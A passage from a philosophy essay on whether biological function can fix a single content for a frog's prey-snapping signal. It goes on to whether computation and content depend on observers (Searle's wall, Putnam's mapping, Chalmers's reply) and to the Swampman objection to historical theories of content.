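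Shea explains success better, because the rat would have learned the route whatever the researchers were interested in. Egan could add the facts about learning to her theory proper and still insist, as she does in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, that "content doesn't causally explain anything". On her view, mentioning content draws attention to part of a network of causes, and the explanation lies in those causes. But when physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules, they didn't conclude that temperature explains nothing. If the causal facts that Shea describes single out one content for each state, then having that content could consist in those facts, and it would explain whatever they explain. If those facts leave several contents possible, and only a researcher's purposes can determine which one applies, Egan is right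 to keep content in the gloss.

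## Whether a function can settle on a single content

Philosophers have mostly tested whether history can single out one content on the example of a frog. Frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. In a pond, these are often flies or other edible insects, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet that someone tosses past it. Some state of the frog's brain, which we can call the snap signal, triggers the tongue. The signal might mean that there is a fly there, that there is food there, or that there is something small, dark and moving there. These contents disagree about which snaps are mistakes:

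| What triggers the signal | *Fly* | *Food* | *Small, dark, moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| A small edible beetle | False | True | True |
| A lead pellet | False | False | True |
| The frog's own leg | False | False | False |

The last row has some basis in observation, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch their own limbs.

### Flies and dark specks

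Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that the frog's evolutionary history can't determine which of these contents is correct. To keep the argument simple, he assumed, unrealistically, that all and only flies in the frog's habitat are small, dark and moving.

1. According to teleosemantics, the signal means whatever selection favoured the frog's detector for detecting.
2. Where the frog's ancestors lived, the flies and the small, dark, moving things were the same things.
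3. So a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have made the same snaps and eaten the same meals.
4. Selection therefore couldn't favour one of these frogs over the other. Selection for detecting flies was also selection for detecting small, dark, moving things.
5. So both descriptions of the detector's function are equally good, and the signal has no single content.

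We could still pick one of the descriptions, but then the content would depend on our choice, which is what teleosemantics was meant to avoid.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor defends step 4 with a story about Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. She keeps the plants that fetch the best prices, and these happen to have the biggest roots. So she selects plants with big roots, but she selects them *for* their price, because she has price in mind. If buyers started to prefer plants with short roots, she would breed those instead. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so Fodor concludes that we can't explain what it selects for the way we explain what Granny selects for, and that "Mother Nature" is a fiction.

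But selection for a property doesn't require a mind. Fodor himself accepts that if selection favoured creatures for having a trait, the trait helped to cause their success. Two properties can always occur together even though only one of them has a certain effect, as with a heart's pumping and its noise. A frog could have lived on pale insects but would have starved on dark pellets. *Darwin and Disjunction* similarly replies to Fodor that a state counts as the solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that biologists' generalisations about how animals forage depend on this.

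So step 4 is wrong. But this doesn't give the signal a single content, because being small, dark and moving also had an effect, which was to set off the snap.

### Eight steps to a meal

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes how the mechanism helped ancestral frogs:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision.
2. The speck casts an image on the frog's retina.
3. The frog's nervous system responds with the snap signal, which varies with the position and speed of the image.
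4. The signal makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue.
5. The tongue meets the speck.
6. The frog swallows the speck.
7. The speck turns out to be an insect.
8. The frog digests it, lives to find a mate, and passes on the mechanism.

The speck's appearance matters at step 3, and its being edible matters at step 8. Selection favoured the mechanism because of the whole sequence.

This problem doesn't depend on Fodor's unrealistic assumption. Suppose that of every 100 dark specks that frogs snap at, 60 are insects and 40 are drifting seeds. Fodor's second premise is then false, because some dark specks aren't insects. But the frogs still get their meals by responding to dark specks, and some of those specks are insects. Both facts help to explain why the mechanism spread.

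Most traits have chains of effects like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Karen Neander's example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They take up more oxygen, which lets them graze on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. They are then better nourished, and so better able to resist disease, escape predators and attract mates. All of these effects explain why the altered haemoglobin spread, so all of them seem to be part of its function. This isn't a problem for a blood protein, but when a signal's function includes several effects, each suggests a different content, and teleosemantics needs a rule for choosing the right one.

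### What the frog needs

On Millikan's rule, a signal's content depends on what uses the signal. The mechanism that controls the tongue has the function of feeding the frog, and in the past it did so only when there was food in front of the frog. So the signal means *food*. *Fly* is too narrow, since an edible beetle would have done just as well, and *small, dark, moving thing* is too broad, since it includes the seeds, which did not feed the frog.

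Papineau points out that it is hard to know where to stop this kind of reasoning. An insect does the frog no good unless it reaches the stomach and the stomach extracts nutrients from it, and the nutrients make no difference to evolution unless the frog reproduces. So the signal might mean *stomach filler*, *source of nutrients* or even *reproduction enhancer*.

Papineau's solution uses what he calls specific functions. To find the specific function of a part, we divide the body into systems, and these into smaller parts, until the part first appears. Its specific function is the most immediate of its useful effects at that level. The heart, for example, helps to circulate oxygen, but so do the lungs, and the heart may be doing its job perfectly even if no oxygen is circulating, so its specific function is to pump. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught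 an insect, even if the stomach fails to digest it. Papineau concludes that the signal means *flying insect*.

Someone might ask why the signal belongs to the prey-catching system and not to a larger system that gets prey into the stomach. Papineau answers that the larger system divides into catching and swallowing, and that we can describe this division without mentioning the signal, which comes in only when we ask how the catching works. In 2003 he had held that the signal's content was indeterminate, but this argument changed his mind.

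Specific functions explain why the content concerns the catch rather than its later effects, but not how to describe what the frog catches. A frog that catches a drifting seed has caught something small, dark and moving, but Papineau would say that the catching system has failed, because only catches of insects led to any benefit. Those catches were beneficial because insects are food, so this reason supports *food* as the content at least as well as *flying insect*.

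### What the frog can detect

Neander looks at what causes the signal. She holds that a sensory system has the function of responding to something if selection favoured the system because that thing caused it to enter a certain state. Size, darkness and movement cause the frog's visual system to produce the snap signal. Whether the speck is nutritious or is a fly makes no difference to the visual system, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the signal means *something small, dark and moving*.

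This argument works whether or not flies and specks always go together. It also avoids the trouble that infected flies and hungry crows caused for Millikan, because the frog's eyes can't detect those either. And it implies that the state that sends the kimu uphill represents red, as Pietroski thought it should.

Neander supported her answer with research on toads, which catch prey in much the same way. Egan's *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (2022) summarises the findings. Toads turn towards long, thin things that move lengthwise, as worms do. Three kinds of cells carry signals about moving things from the eye, but their responses don't match the toad's behaviour. The responses of T5-2 cells, which are further along, match it much more closely. When these cells are active, the toad turns towards the stimulus. They would not respond to a worm that didn't look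 like one, so *moving worm-like thing* describes what they respond to more accurately than *prey* or *toad food*. Egan thinks this should settle the matter among teleosemanticists, though she isn't one herself.

Neander's answer implies that a frog that swallows a lead pellet has not misrepresented anything. Her theory leaves some room for error, since the signal is false when a brain-damaged frog snaps at its own leg. But swallowing the pellet is the case most people would call a mistake. Dennett observes that if the signal means only that something dark is moving, the error must come later in the brain. That is plausible for a person who mistakes a raisin for a fly, since the person sees a small dark thing and then draws the wrong conclusion. But a frog may have no later state that represents food, in which case it has not made a mistake.

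Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumed in 1995 that a healthy animal's traits can't fail just because the surroundings are unhelpful. He has a point, since healthy sperm often fail to fertilize an egg. But her later argument relies on what the visual system can respond to, and it doesn't seem to need that assumption.

### Neander and the retina

Light and retinal images also cause the signal, so Neander needs another rule to explain why it isn't about them. She proposes that a sensory state R means that C is present if:

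1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer in the causal chain, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's visual system responds to a pattern of light as a means of responding to the speck, not the other way around, so the signal is about the speck.

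Price and Artiga have questioned whether the second clause fits the rest of Neander's theory. One reason for doubt is that her basic idea concerns only what the system can respond to, while "a means" suggests a question about what the response is good for. If that question is allowed, responding to specks was itself a means of getting food. Neander can answer that the visual system never responded to food as such, so *food* fails the first clause.

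According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte instead objects that the theory, though consistent, gives implausible contents in some imaginary cases and arguably in some real ones, such as smell. Suppose an insect finds rotting fruit by responding to molecules in the air. If this is a means of responding to the fruit, then on this theory the insect's state represents the fruit, even though it seems at least as natural to say that the insect smells an odour. This is partly why Schulte prefers to explain distal content by constancy mechanisms.

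Neander holds that a state can represent only what helps to cause it. Ganson objects that the visual system sometimes estimates distance from cues that are statistically but not causally related to it. On Neander's view, the resulting states seem unable to represent distance.

### Combining the frog's needs and abilities

Nicholas Agar argues that the signal means *small, dark, moving food*. He includes both the speck's appearance and its nutritional value in the content because both helped to explain why the mechanism spread. On this view, the signal is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. But other properties of the insects mattered too, such as being light enough for the tongue to pull in and soft enough to swallow, and it isn't clear why the content should leave them out.

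Manolo Martínez asks why appearance and nutritional value went together so often. They did so because many of the specks belonged to a natural kind, by which he means a group whose members share a cluster of properties for some underlying reason, as flies do because of their common biology. He argues that the signal represents the kind that explains the cluster, so it means something like *fly*. This gives a principled reason for leaving seeds and pellets out of the content. His argument is less convincing if the frogs lived on flies, beetles and moths, because then either several kinds explain the frogs' success or the relevant kind is much broader than flies. Marc Artiga has combined Martínez's proposal with Millikan's theory and extended it to states that don't represent natural kinds.

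| Content | Who proposes it | Reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Food* | Millikan | Snapping fed frogs only when food was there | It is hard to keep out *healthy food with no crow nearby* |
| *Flying insect* | Papineau | Catching insects is the prey-catching system's own job | The reason supports *food* equally well |
| *Something small, dark and moving* | Neander | The visual system can't respond to anything else about the insect | Snapping at a pellet isn't a mistake |
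| *Small, dark, moving food* | Agar | Appearance and nutritional value both helped to cause selection | Other useful properties seem to belong in the content too |
| *Fly* | Martínez | The natural kind explains why the other properties go together | Frogs also eat other insects |

### Living with several contents

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga says that a theory has an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. He thinks we generally assume that a state has one content, even when we disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

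Dennett doesn't share this assumption. As with the symmetry detectors, he thinks no deeper fact about the frog decides between interpretations that are equally well supported. But he does think some interpretations are better than others. He rejects contents such as *fly or pellet or dark moving spot*, which bring back the disjunction problem, and asks instead what the signal is useful for.

Bergman has worked out in more detail what it would mean for a state to have several contents. On this view, the snap signal really has every content that meets the theory's conditions. Bergman calls this set the signal's indeterminacy profile and argues that it can do everything we want a single content to do.

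Content is supposed to determine when a state is correct. Bergman counts a signal as correct if it resembles the signals that helped ancestral frogs. A signal resembles them in one respect if a speck triggers it, and in another if the speck is an insect. So a signal triggered by a pellet is correct in one respect and incorrect in the other.

We also expect a state's content to make sense of behaviour and to describe the information the state carries. *Insect* makes better sense of the snap, since a frog has more reason to snap at an insect than at a speck. But *speck* describes the information better, because in the pond with the drifting seeds, a speck is there practically every time the signal occurs, while an insect is there only 60 times out of 100. We understand the signal better if we know both contents than if we know only one.

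The signal can carry several pieces of information at once, and snapping can make sense in light of all of them, because they are compatible. Neither would be possible if the theory implied that the signal meant both *there is an insect here* and *there is no insect here*.

One difficulty is that we normally think a belief is simply true or false, not true in some respects. Bergman suggests separating the correctness of a representation from truth, but admits that someone would then have to explain how we can call sentences and beliefs true. This is a bigger problem for human beliefs than for frogs' signals, because we want to be able to say that the belief that there is a fly in the soup is true, but don't need to say this of a frog's signal.

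The retina is a more serious problem. Every successful snap also involved an image on the frog's retina, so in the bare version of teleosemantics that Bergman defends, *there is an image of this kind on my retina* is one of the signal's contents. Hardly anyone finds that plausible. Bergman says we could either accept the retinal content or add a rule that excludes it, but doesn't choose between them. Without such a rule, human vision would seem to have retinal contents as well.

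Bergman hopes that the indeterminacy won't spread to human beliefs, but Martínez has given a reason to think it might. One example is the belief that there was food in the volcano Pinatubo while it was erupting. Nobody could have used this belief to get a meal, so past successes can't directly fix its content. Many rules for mapping beliefs to the world assign the same contents to every belief that ever helped anyone but different contents to this one. Bergman expects teleosemantics to find a way of choosing among the rules but has not yet said how. Millikan's comparison with new bee dances suggests a way, since the ability to form the belief comes from combining concepts that were useful elsewhere. Someone would still have to show that the way these concepts combine in useful beliefs also applies to the belief about the volcano.

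### Egan's choice of contents

Egan has a simpler account of the disagreement about the frog, which is that theorists are trying to explain different things. In a comment on her précis, she points out that the snap signal correlates with the presence of flies, of food and of anything small, dark and moving. Theorists can therefore interpret the state differently without being mistaken about the frog. They may choose *fly* to explain the frog's role in its environment, *food* to explain how the process helps the frog survive, or *small, dark, moving thing* to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works.

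A reader of the blog objected that interpretation comes in much earlier. We could describe the processes in a frog purely in terms of chemistry or heat, so even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" interprets it. The reader concluded that Egan can't separate the theory from the gloss. She replied that scientists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but that their explanation needn't use it. This seems right. An engineer may investigate a bridge collapse because people are upset about it, but the explanation can be a cracked bolt, which doesn't depend on anyone being upset.

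In her 2022 article, Egan also argues that scientists don't appeal to selected functions when they explain how a toad recognises prey. They find the T5-2 cells and work out what activates them, and they don't need to know what selection favoured the cells for. She thinks the function a system computes provides a standard of correctness, regardless of the system's history. If an adding machine receives 57 and 43 and produces 99, it has made a mistake, because the function it computes is addition.

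That standard doesn't explain why responding to the pellet is a mistake, since a frog's visual system may process a pellet as correctly as it processes a fly. To count only the response to the pellet as a mistake, Egan has to appeal to our interest in how frogs feed themselves. Millikan can appeal to the fact that flies fed the frog's ancestors and pellets didn't, which would be true even if nobody had ever been interested in frogs.

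### Whether the disagreement supports Egan

The debate about the frog is roughly what we would expect if Egan were right. Philosophers on all sides can accept Bergman's eight steps. They mainly disagree about which of the steps should determine the content, and their answers tend to match what they want to explain. Neander argues that the content she assigns is the right one for scientific explanations of how frogs see. That is a good reason to use it in those explanations, but Egan says that reasons of this kind guide every choice of content.

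However, a disagreement between theories doesn't show that any of them is indeterminate. Millikan's rule and Neander's rule are each meant to give the frog's signal one content. If one rule is correct, the other is wrong, even if philosophers still argue about which.

A better reply for teleosemanticists is that the main rival contents correspond to real facts about the frog's history. Selection favoured the visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things, and it favoured snapping because this caught food. Both facts hold regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Similarly, two geographers may place a river's source at different springs because one looks for the most distant and the other for the largest, but both springs are real.

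This reply protects the facts but is still a partial concession to Egan. If we are free to use the word "content" for either fact, we are also free to decide whether the frog was wrong about the pellet, whereas teleosemanticists wanted the frog's history to determine that.

They can add that the frog is an unusually bad test case because so little processing happens between its eyes and its tongue. Papineau notes that frogs seem to have no general system for making decisions. Separate visual channels guide catching prey, avoiding obstacles, and jumping away from looming threats, and brain damage can remove one of these abilities while leaving the others. The snap signal has only one use, so nothing in the frog distinguishes seeing a speck from seeing food.

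A more complicated animal might use the same visual state to catch insects when it is hungry, to avoid them when they sting, and to follow them back to a nest. Only the content *small, dark, moving thing* would suit all three uses. The animal could also have a separate state that means *food*. The rival contents would then belong to different vehicles, and an experimenter could try to produce one state without the other. Humans have separate states like these, since someone can see a dark speck on a cake and wonder whether it is a fly or a raisin.

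The frog example supports Egan's view of very simple states more than her view of content in general. The frog's history rules out *lily pad*, but it may not settle whether the signal means *speck* or *food*, and for such a simple signal it is reasonable to let the theorist decide. If a system uses its states in more ways, those uses could rule out many of the remaining contents. This also matters for neural networks such as Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves in a board game, because one of its states might mean that a disc is black or that it belongs to the player about to move.

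## Whether interpreted content depends on the observer

If theorists may decide for themselves whether a frog's signal means *speck* or *food*, we might doubt that the signal really means anything. This doubt is behind a common objection to interpretational theories:

1. Interpretational theories make the content of a state depend on what interpreters find useful.
2. If something depends on interpreters, it is not a fact about the system they are interpreting.
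3. So if these theories are true, it is never a fact about a system that it represents something.

Dennett has to resist this conclusion because he thinks beliefs are real patterns. Egan accepts something close to it for content about the outside world, but she needs to show that it doesn't apply to the computations she regards as real.

### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle (1990) argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that what an object computes depends on the observer. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. But a computer only needs parts that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and other writers had described computers made of trained pigeons, or of cats, mice and cheese. Searle thought that, on the usual definition, a big enough object would compute anything. The wall behind him, for example, would be running WordStar,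 a word processor of the time, because it contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure.

Preston points out that Searle considered a separate argument more fundamental. Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that symbols still wouldn't be physical features of the world, as mass is. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it as one. Similarly, we might find events in a brain that match the structure of a word processor, but Searle held that they would be a computation only if somebody interpreted them that way, whereas a heart pumps blood however anyone interprets it.

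Searle did not conclude that thoughts lack content. He believed that thoughts have their content intrinsically and that computations don't.

### Putnam's mapping

Searle did not say how to find WordStar in the wall, but two years earlier, in *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam had described a method for simpler machines called finite automata. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (David Chalmers, 1996) explains and criticises this method. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and rules that determine which state comes next. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object implements every automaton that takes no input.

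A simple traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Suppose a rock lies in the sun and warms by a tenth of a degree each minute.

| Minute starting | Temperature of the rock | State of the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.0–20.1°C | Red |
| 12:01 | 20.1–20.2°C | Green |
| 12:02 | 20.2–20.3°C | Amber |
| 12:03 | 20.3–20.4°C | Red |
| 12:04 | 20.4–20.5°C | Green |
| 12:05 | 20.5–20.6°C | Amber |

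We can now say that the rock is in state R when its temperature is in either of the ranges next to "Red", and define states G and A in the same way. For six minutes, the rock goes from R to G to A twice, just as the traffic light does. Putnam used the rock's complete physical state instead of its temperature. He argued that this state never repeats, because outside radiation keeps changing the rock, so the method works for any object and any number of states.

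Putnam accepted that nobody can assign inputs and outputs to a rock this freely. But he claimed that any system with inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If Putnam is right, the first machine is also testing for primes.

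This would be a serious problem for Egan. Her theory proper includes the algorithm by which the visual system finds sharp changes in light. If Putnam were right, anything that found them would be using every possible algorithm for finding them, and a theorist could choose the algorithm as freely as the gloss.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that the rock followed the right sequence only because the sun kept shining. If a cloud had arrived at 12:01, the rock might have cooled and gone from G back to R, whereas a traffic light would still have gone from green to amber. To implement an automaton, an object must follow the rules reliably, however it came to be in a given state.

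It must also follow the rules for states that don't occur. Suppose a fault would make the traffic light flash and then turn red. Nothing about the rock corresponds to this rule. The rock matches only what the traffic light did on one occasion, as a video would.

Chalmers then shows that both objections are surprisingly easy to get around. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set.

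| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Flashing |
| 2 | Green | Red |
| 3 | Amber | Green |
| 4 | Red | Amber |

With a clock and a dial, the object follows the rules whether or not there are clouds. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from flashing to red, as the rules require. Chalmers thinks most objects contain something that can serve as a clock, such as radioactive atoms, and something that can serve as a dial, such as marks on a surface. He concludes that most objects implement every automaton without inputs, and that these automata are too simple to tell us anything about minds.

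Adding inputs helps, because the object must then follow the right rule for every input it might have received. But it isn't enough, because the machine that always prints 0 still counts as testing for primes if it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

Chalmers solves the problem by considering automata with many parts, like the cells in the Game of Life. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and each region must change in the right way for every combination of states that the regions might be in. An object could still meet these conditions trivially if each region kept a record of what all the regions had been doing. But with three regions, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long, so no real object could keep them for more than a moment. Dennett's answer to Block's lookup table relies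 on the same kind of exponential growth.

### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers admits that an impossibly large cheating object would still pass his test, though he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule but leaves others to define one. He also suspects that the condition about separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory.

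The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a stricter test, which Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024. If several physical states count as red, each must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the word "red" does. The rock fails this test because a temperature of 20.05°C also indicates that the light is red for the first time, which "red" alone doesn't.

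In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) disputes Chalmers's view that what an object would have done matters. Bishop defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that for a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. This is a fair challenge when the question is about conscious experience. Chalmers cites Tim Maudlin's doubt that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change what the system experiences. The challenge is much weaker for computation, because a calculator stuck on 7 isn't adding, even when someone enters 3 + 4.

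Jack Copeland also objected that Putnam's mapping comes too late to help with prediction. To find out which temperatures will count as red after 12:06, we first have to work out when the traffic light will be red, so neither the rock nor the light helps us to predict the other. Rocks and walls therefore pose little problem for Dennett, who counts an interpretation only if it makes prediction easier. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) turns a similar idea into a formal test, on which a system has a pattern if a short program can interpret the system as having it. A program that found WordStar in Searle's wall would presumably be enormous, because it would need to list the molecules' positions moment by moment. Unrestricted mappings cause the same problem when researchers try to match a trained neural network to an algorithm.

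Even with these restrictions, one object can implement several automata. Chalmers accepts this. He thinks that whether each description fits is objective, and that our purposes affect only which one we use. He expects that a powerful computer running two sophisticated AI programs would have two minds. Shagrir thinks that such cases undermine the idea that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. Egan thinks they show only that a mechanism may really compute more than one function.

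Searle would say that this misses his deeper point, which is that a pattern in the brain isn't a computation until somebody interprets it. But he accepts that we could discover the pattern, and Egan's theory proper needs little more than that, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call the pattern a computation. Searle's comparison with the heart also helps his opponents. If a heart can pump without anyone regarding it as a pump, then a brain circuit that evolved because it subtracts the hand's position from a cup's position can presumably subtract without anyone regarding it as a calculator.

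Chalmers gives Egan good reason to think that a visual system really does smooth an image and find the sharp changes in it. But this does not settle whether the system's states represent edges or shadows, and the objection still applies to Egan's answer to that question.

### Who interprets the interpreters

A second form of the objection is that interpretational theories are circular. Suppose Ann interprets a chess computer as believing that its rook is in danger.

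1. The computer has this belief only because Ann interprets it that way.
2. To interpret the computer, Ann needs beliefs about it.
3. Ann has those beliefs only because somebody interprets her, say Bob.
4. Bob needs beliefs about Ann, so somebody must interpret Bob, and so on.

The chain either goes on forever, comes back to Ann, or ends with someone whose thoughts have content without an interpreter. In the last case, the theory is false of that person.

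Searle raised a version of this problem for computation. A computer from a shop has a user who treats its voltages as symbols. If the brain is a computer, he asked, "who is the user?" Marr's theory of vision ends with a description of a three-dimensional scene, but there is no little person in the brain to read it. Dennett and others reply that we can replace the little person with a series of stupider ones. One who multiplies needs help only from one who can add, who needs help only from one who can handle binary digits, and so on until the only task left is flipping switches. Searle objects that someone must still treat the positions of the switches as 0 and 1. If Chalmers is right, this doesn't matter, because the switches work the same way whether or not anyone treats them as digits.

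That reply doesn't help with Ann and Bob, whose beliefs are about something. Here Dennett rejects step 1. If someone rewrote his pictures of black squares as a string of letters and numbers, nobody would notice the squares, but the pattern would still be in the data. Dennett's interpreter is an ideal one, so the computer likewise has its belief as long as the interpretation would succeed, whether or not Ann ever sits down to play.

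Dennett admits that this leaves a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", since a pattern is by definition something that an observer could recognise. The link raises the question of whether his account is circular, because he explains belief as what a successful interpretation attributes, and interpretations consist of sentences that already mean something, such as "the rook is in danger". So he explains when a system has a belief with a certain content, but not how anything came to have content. For that, he relies on natural selection, as he did with the coin detector. This avoids the circle because natural selection has no beliefs to interpret.

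Egan answers that her theory never needed the chain. The vehicles in a frog's brain would compute the same function even if nobody had ever studied frogs, and only the gloss varies with the scientist. In a passage from her book that Mace and Roskies quote, she writes that a theory that uses content in this way "incurs no explanatory debt". Mace and Roskies suspect that she puts content outside the theory merely to avoid an explanation that other theories struggle to give.

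Egan has independent arguments for treating content as part of a gloss. But a scientist who calls a state in a frog's brain a fly detector does so for a purpose, and a purpose is itself a state with content. Egan can say the same about the scientist as about the frog, that the brain contains vehicles and somebody may add a gloss to them. This is consistent, but it makes all content part of some gloss. Though a science of vision may never need to explain why a scientist's thoughts are about flies, the question is still sensible, and teleosemantics at least tries to answer it.

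### Three kinds of dependence

Content might depend on an actual observer, a possible observer or an explanatory purpose, and the objection does not distinguish between these kinds of dependence on interpreters.

The value of a ten-pound note depends on actual observers. The note is worth ten pounds only because people treat it that way, and if everyone disappeared, it would be just a piece of paper. Searle thinks computation depends on observers in the same way. If content did too, premise 2 would be roughly right, and the chain of interpreters would be a real problem. But neither Dennett nor Egan is committed to that view. Egan does say that people always attribute content for some purpose, but the states of frogs' brains correlated with flies long before there were biologists, so *fly* would have been a suitable gloss even then.

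Solubility depends only on what would happen. Sugar in an unopened packet is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Beliefs, as Dennett understands them, depend on possible observers in much the same way. Premise 2 is false for this kind of dependence, because solubility is a fact about the sugar. An interpretation also doesn't succeed just because interpreters are pleased with it. Many people find astrology useful, yet Dennett observes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on its patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

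McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 4, 6 are the pattern 4, 4, 4, 4 plus the noise −1, 1, 0, 2, but also the pattern 90, 0, 90, 0 plus the noise −87, 5, −86, 6. Scientists often find several patterns in the same data and explain each by a different cause. The sea's surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

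Dennett's test seems to exclude the pattern of 90s, because describing the pattern and its noise takes longer than listing the four numbers. McAllister thinks this kind of test isn't good enough. But he concludes that there are too many real patterns, not that patterns depend on whoever looks for them. If he is right, an interpreter would need some reason to prefer one pattern to another, and that reason might be a purpose.

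Counting depends on our purposes in a harmless way. Frege pointed out that the same pile can be one deck or fifty-two cards. Once we choose to count cards, the pile determines the answer. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) defends a similar view of computation. Even if an object implements every automaton, it isn't trivial to say that it implements a particular one under a way of regarding it that suits the context.

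Egan's glosses depend on purposes too, but having a purpose doesn't make every gloss acceptable. Orlandi points out that a content's plausibility depends on facts about the frog and its pond: how the mechanism works, what system it belongs to and what surroundings it works in.

Dennett also accepts a little of this dependence. Suppose Brown and Jones are betting on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often but takes much longer to apply. Both can make money, and which pattern to use depends on how much time they have and how costly mistakes are. Dennett also leaves the choice between the two interpretations of Ella to the observer.

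Usefulness can also be evidence that something is real. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, describes the standard form of scientific realism, on which we should believe in representations if and only if our best-supported theories use them to explain things. This helps against a careless version of premise 2, but it doesn't help Egan. Usefulness is our reason for believing in electrons, but they would exist even if we had no use for them. Egan, by contrast, thinks our purposes help make *food* the right content.

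So no single kind of dependence makes the whole argument work. If the dependence is on actual observers, premise 1 is false of both theories. If it is on possible observers, premise 1 is true of Dennett's theory, but premise 2 is false. If it is on purposes, premise 1 is true of Egan's theory, and premise 2 is partly true, because the facts about the frog are compatible with several contents. It follows only that no fact about the frog alone makes one of these the content of its signal.

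### Whether selected functions depend on purposes

Teleosemantics doesn't make content depend on observers, actual or possible. Hearts had the function of pumping long before anyone could have noticed. It is less clear whether teleosemantics also avoids making content depend on purposes, because functions explain why selection favoured something, and such explanations usually involve a comparison.

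Selection favoured frogs that snap at small, dark, moving things over other frogs. If the others never snapped at anything moving, the successful frogs did better because they got food. If the others also snapped at falling leaves, the successful frogs did better because they responded only to small, dark things. Someone interested in the first comparison will say the mechanism is for getting food, and someone interested in the second will say it is for detecting small, dark things.

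Evolutionary history can partly settle which comparison is correct. There is a fact about which kinds of frogs the successful ones competed with, even if nobody will ever know it. If no frog ever snapped at leaves, selection never favoured ignoring leaves. But over millions of years there were probably many kinds of rivals, so several of these comparisons may be correct. A teleosemanticist then needs a rule for choosing among them, such as Millikan's or Neander's, or has to let the choice depend on what we want to explain.

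Even then, the theorist's purposes would matter less than they do on Egan's view, because the frog's history would determine the possible standards of correctness and the theorist would only choose between them.

The circularity would return if the theorist's own thoughts were as indefinite as the frog's signal, because someone else's purposes would then have to determine what the theorist's purposes were. But people, unlike frogs, have separate states for *speck* and *food*, so the content of their thoughts depends less on an interpreter.

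## Whether history matters, and whether training gives networks functions

Teleosemantics avoids depending on observers by making content depend on the past. So two physically identical systems could differ in what they represent, or in whether they represent anything. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. It also matters for neural networks, because anyone with a network's file can duplicate the network exactly.

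### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes to Davidson's house and chats with his friends, who notice nothing odd. If one of them asks whether it is raining, a state of Swampman's brain makes him say "yes", as the same state would have in Davidson.

On an etiological theory of function, this brain state has no function, because neither evolution nor learning shaped any part of Swampman. His eyes and heart don't have the functions of seeing and pumping either. If content depends on functions of this kind, his brain states have no content. When he says "yes", he has no belief, true or false, about whether it is raining.

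Karen Neander replied in 1991 that we shouldn't trust our reaction to the Swampman story. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without selection or design, so we are used to inferring functions from intricate structure. That inference is reliable for real animals but not for Swampman.

This is plausible for eyes but less so for thoughts, because Swampman may be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many philosophers think whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red. But then it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is already a state with content. Dretske rejected the claim that consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, and Neander and Papineau instead rejected the claim that a conscious being must have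 states with content, though both of these claims seem obvious.

In 1996, Millikan and Neander both compared thoughts to water. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H2O, but there couldn't be any, because water is H2O. In the same way, if having thoughts is having states with the right history, we can imagine a Swampman with thoughts, but there couldn't be one. The comparison shows only that our intuition that Swampman has thoughts could be wrong. Chemists had independent evidence that water is H2O, and teleosemanticists need independent evidence for their theory, such as success in explaining how real animals make mistakes.

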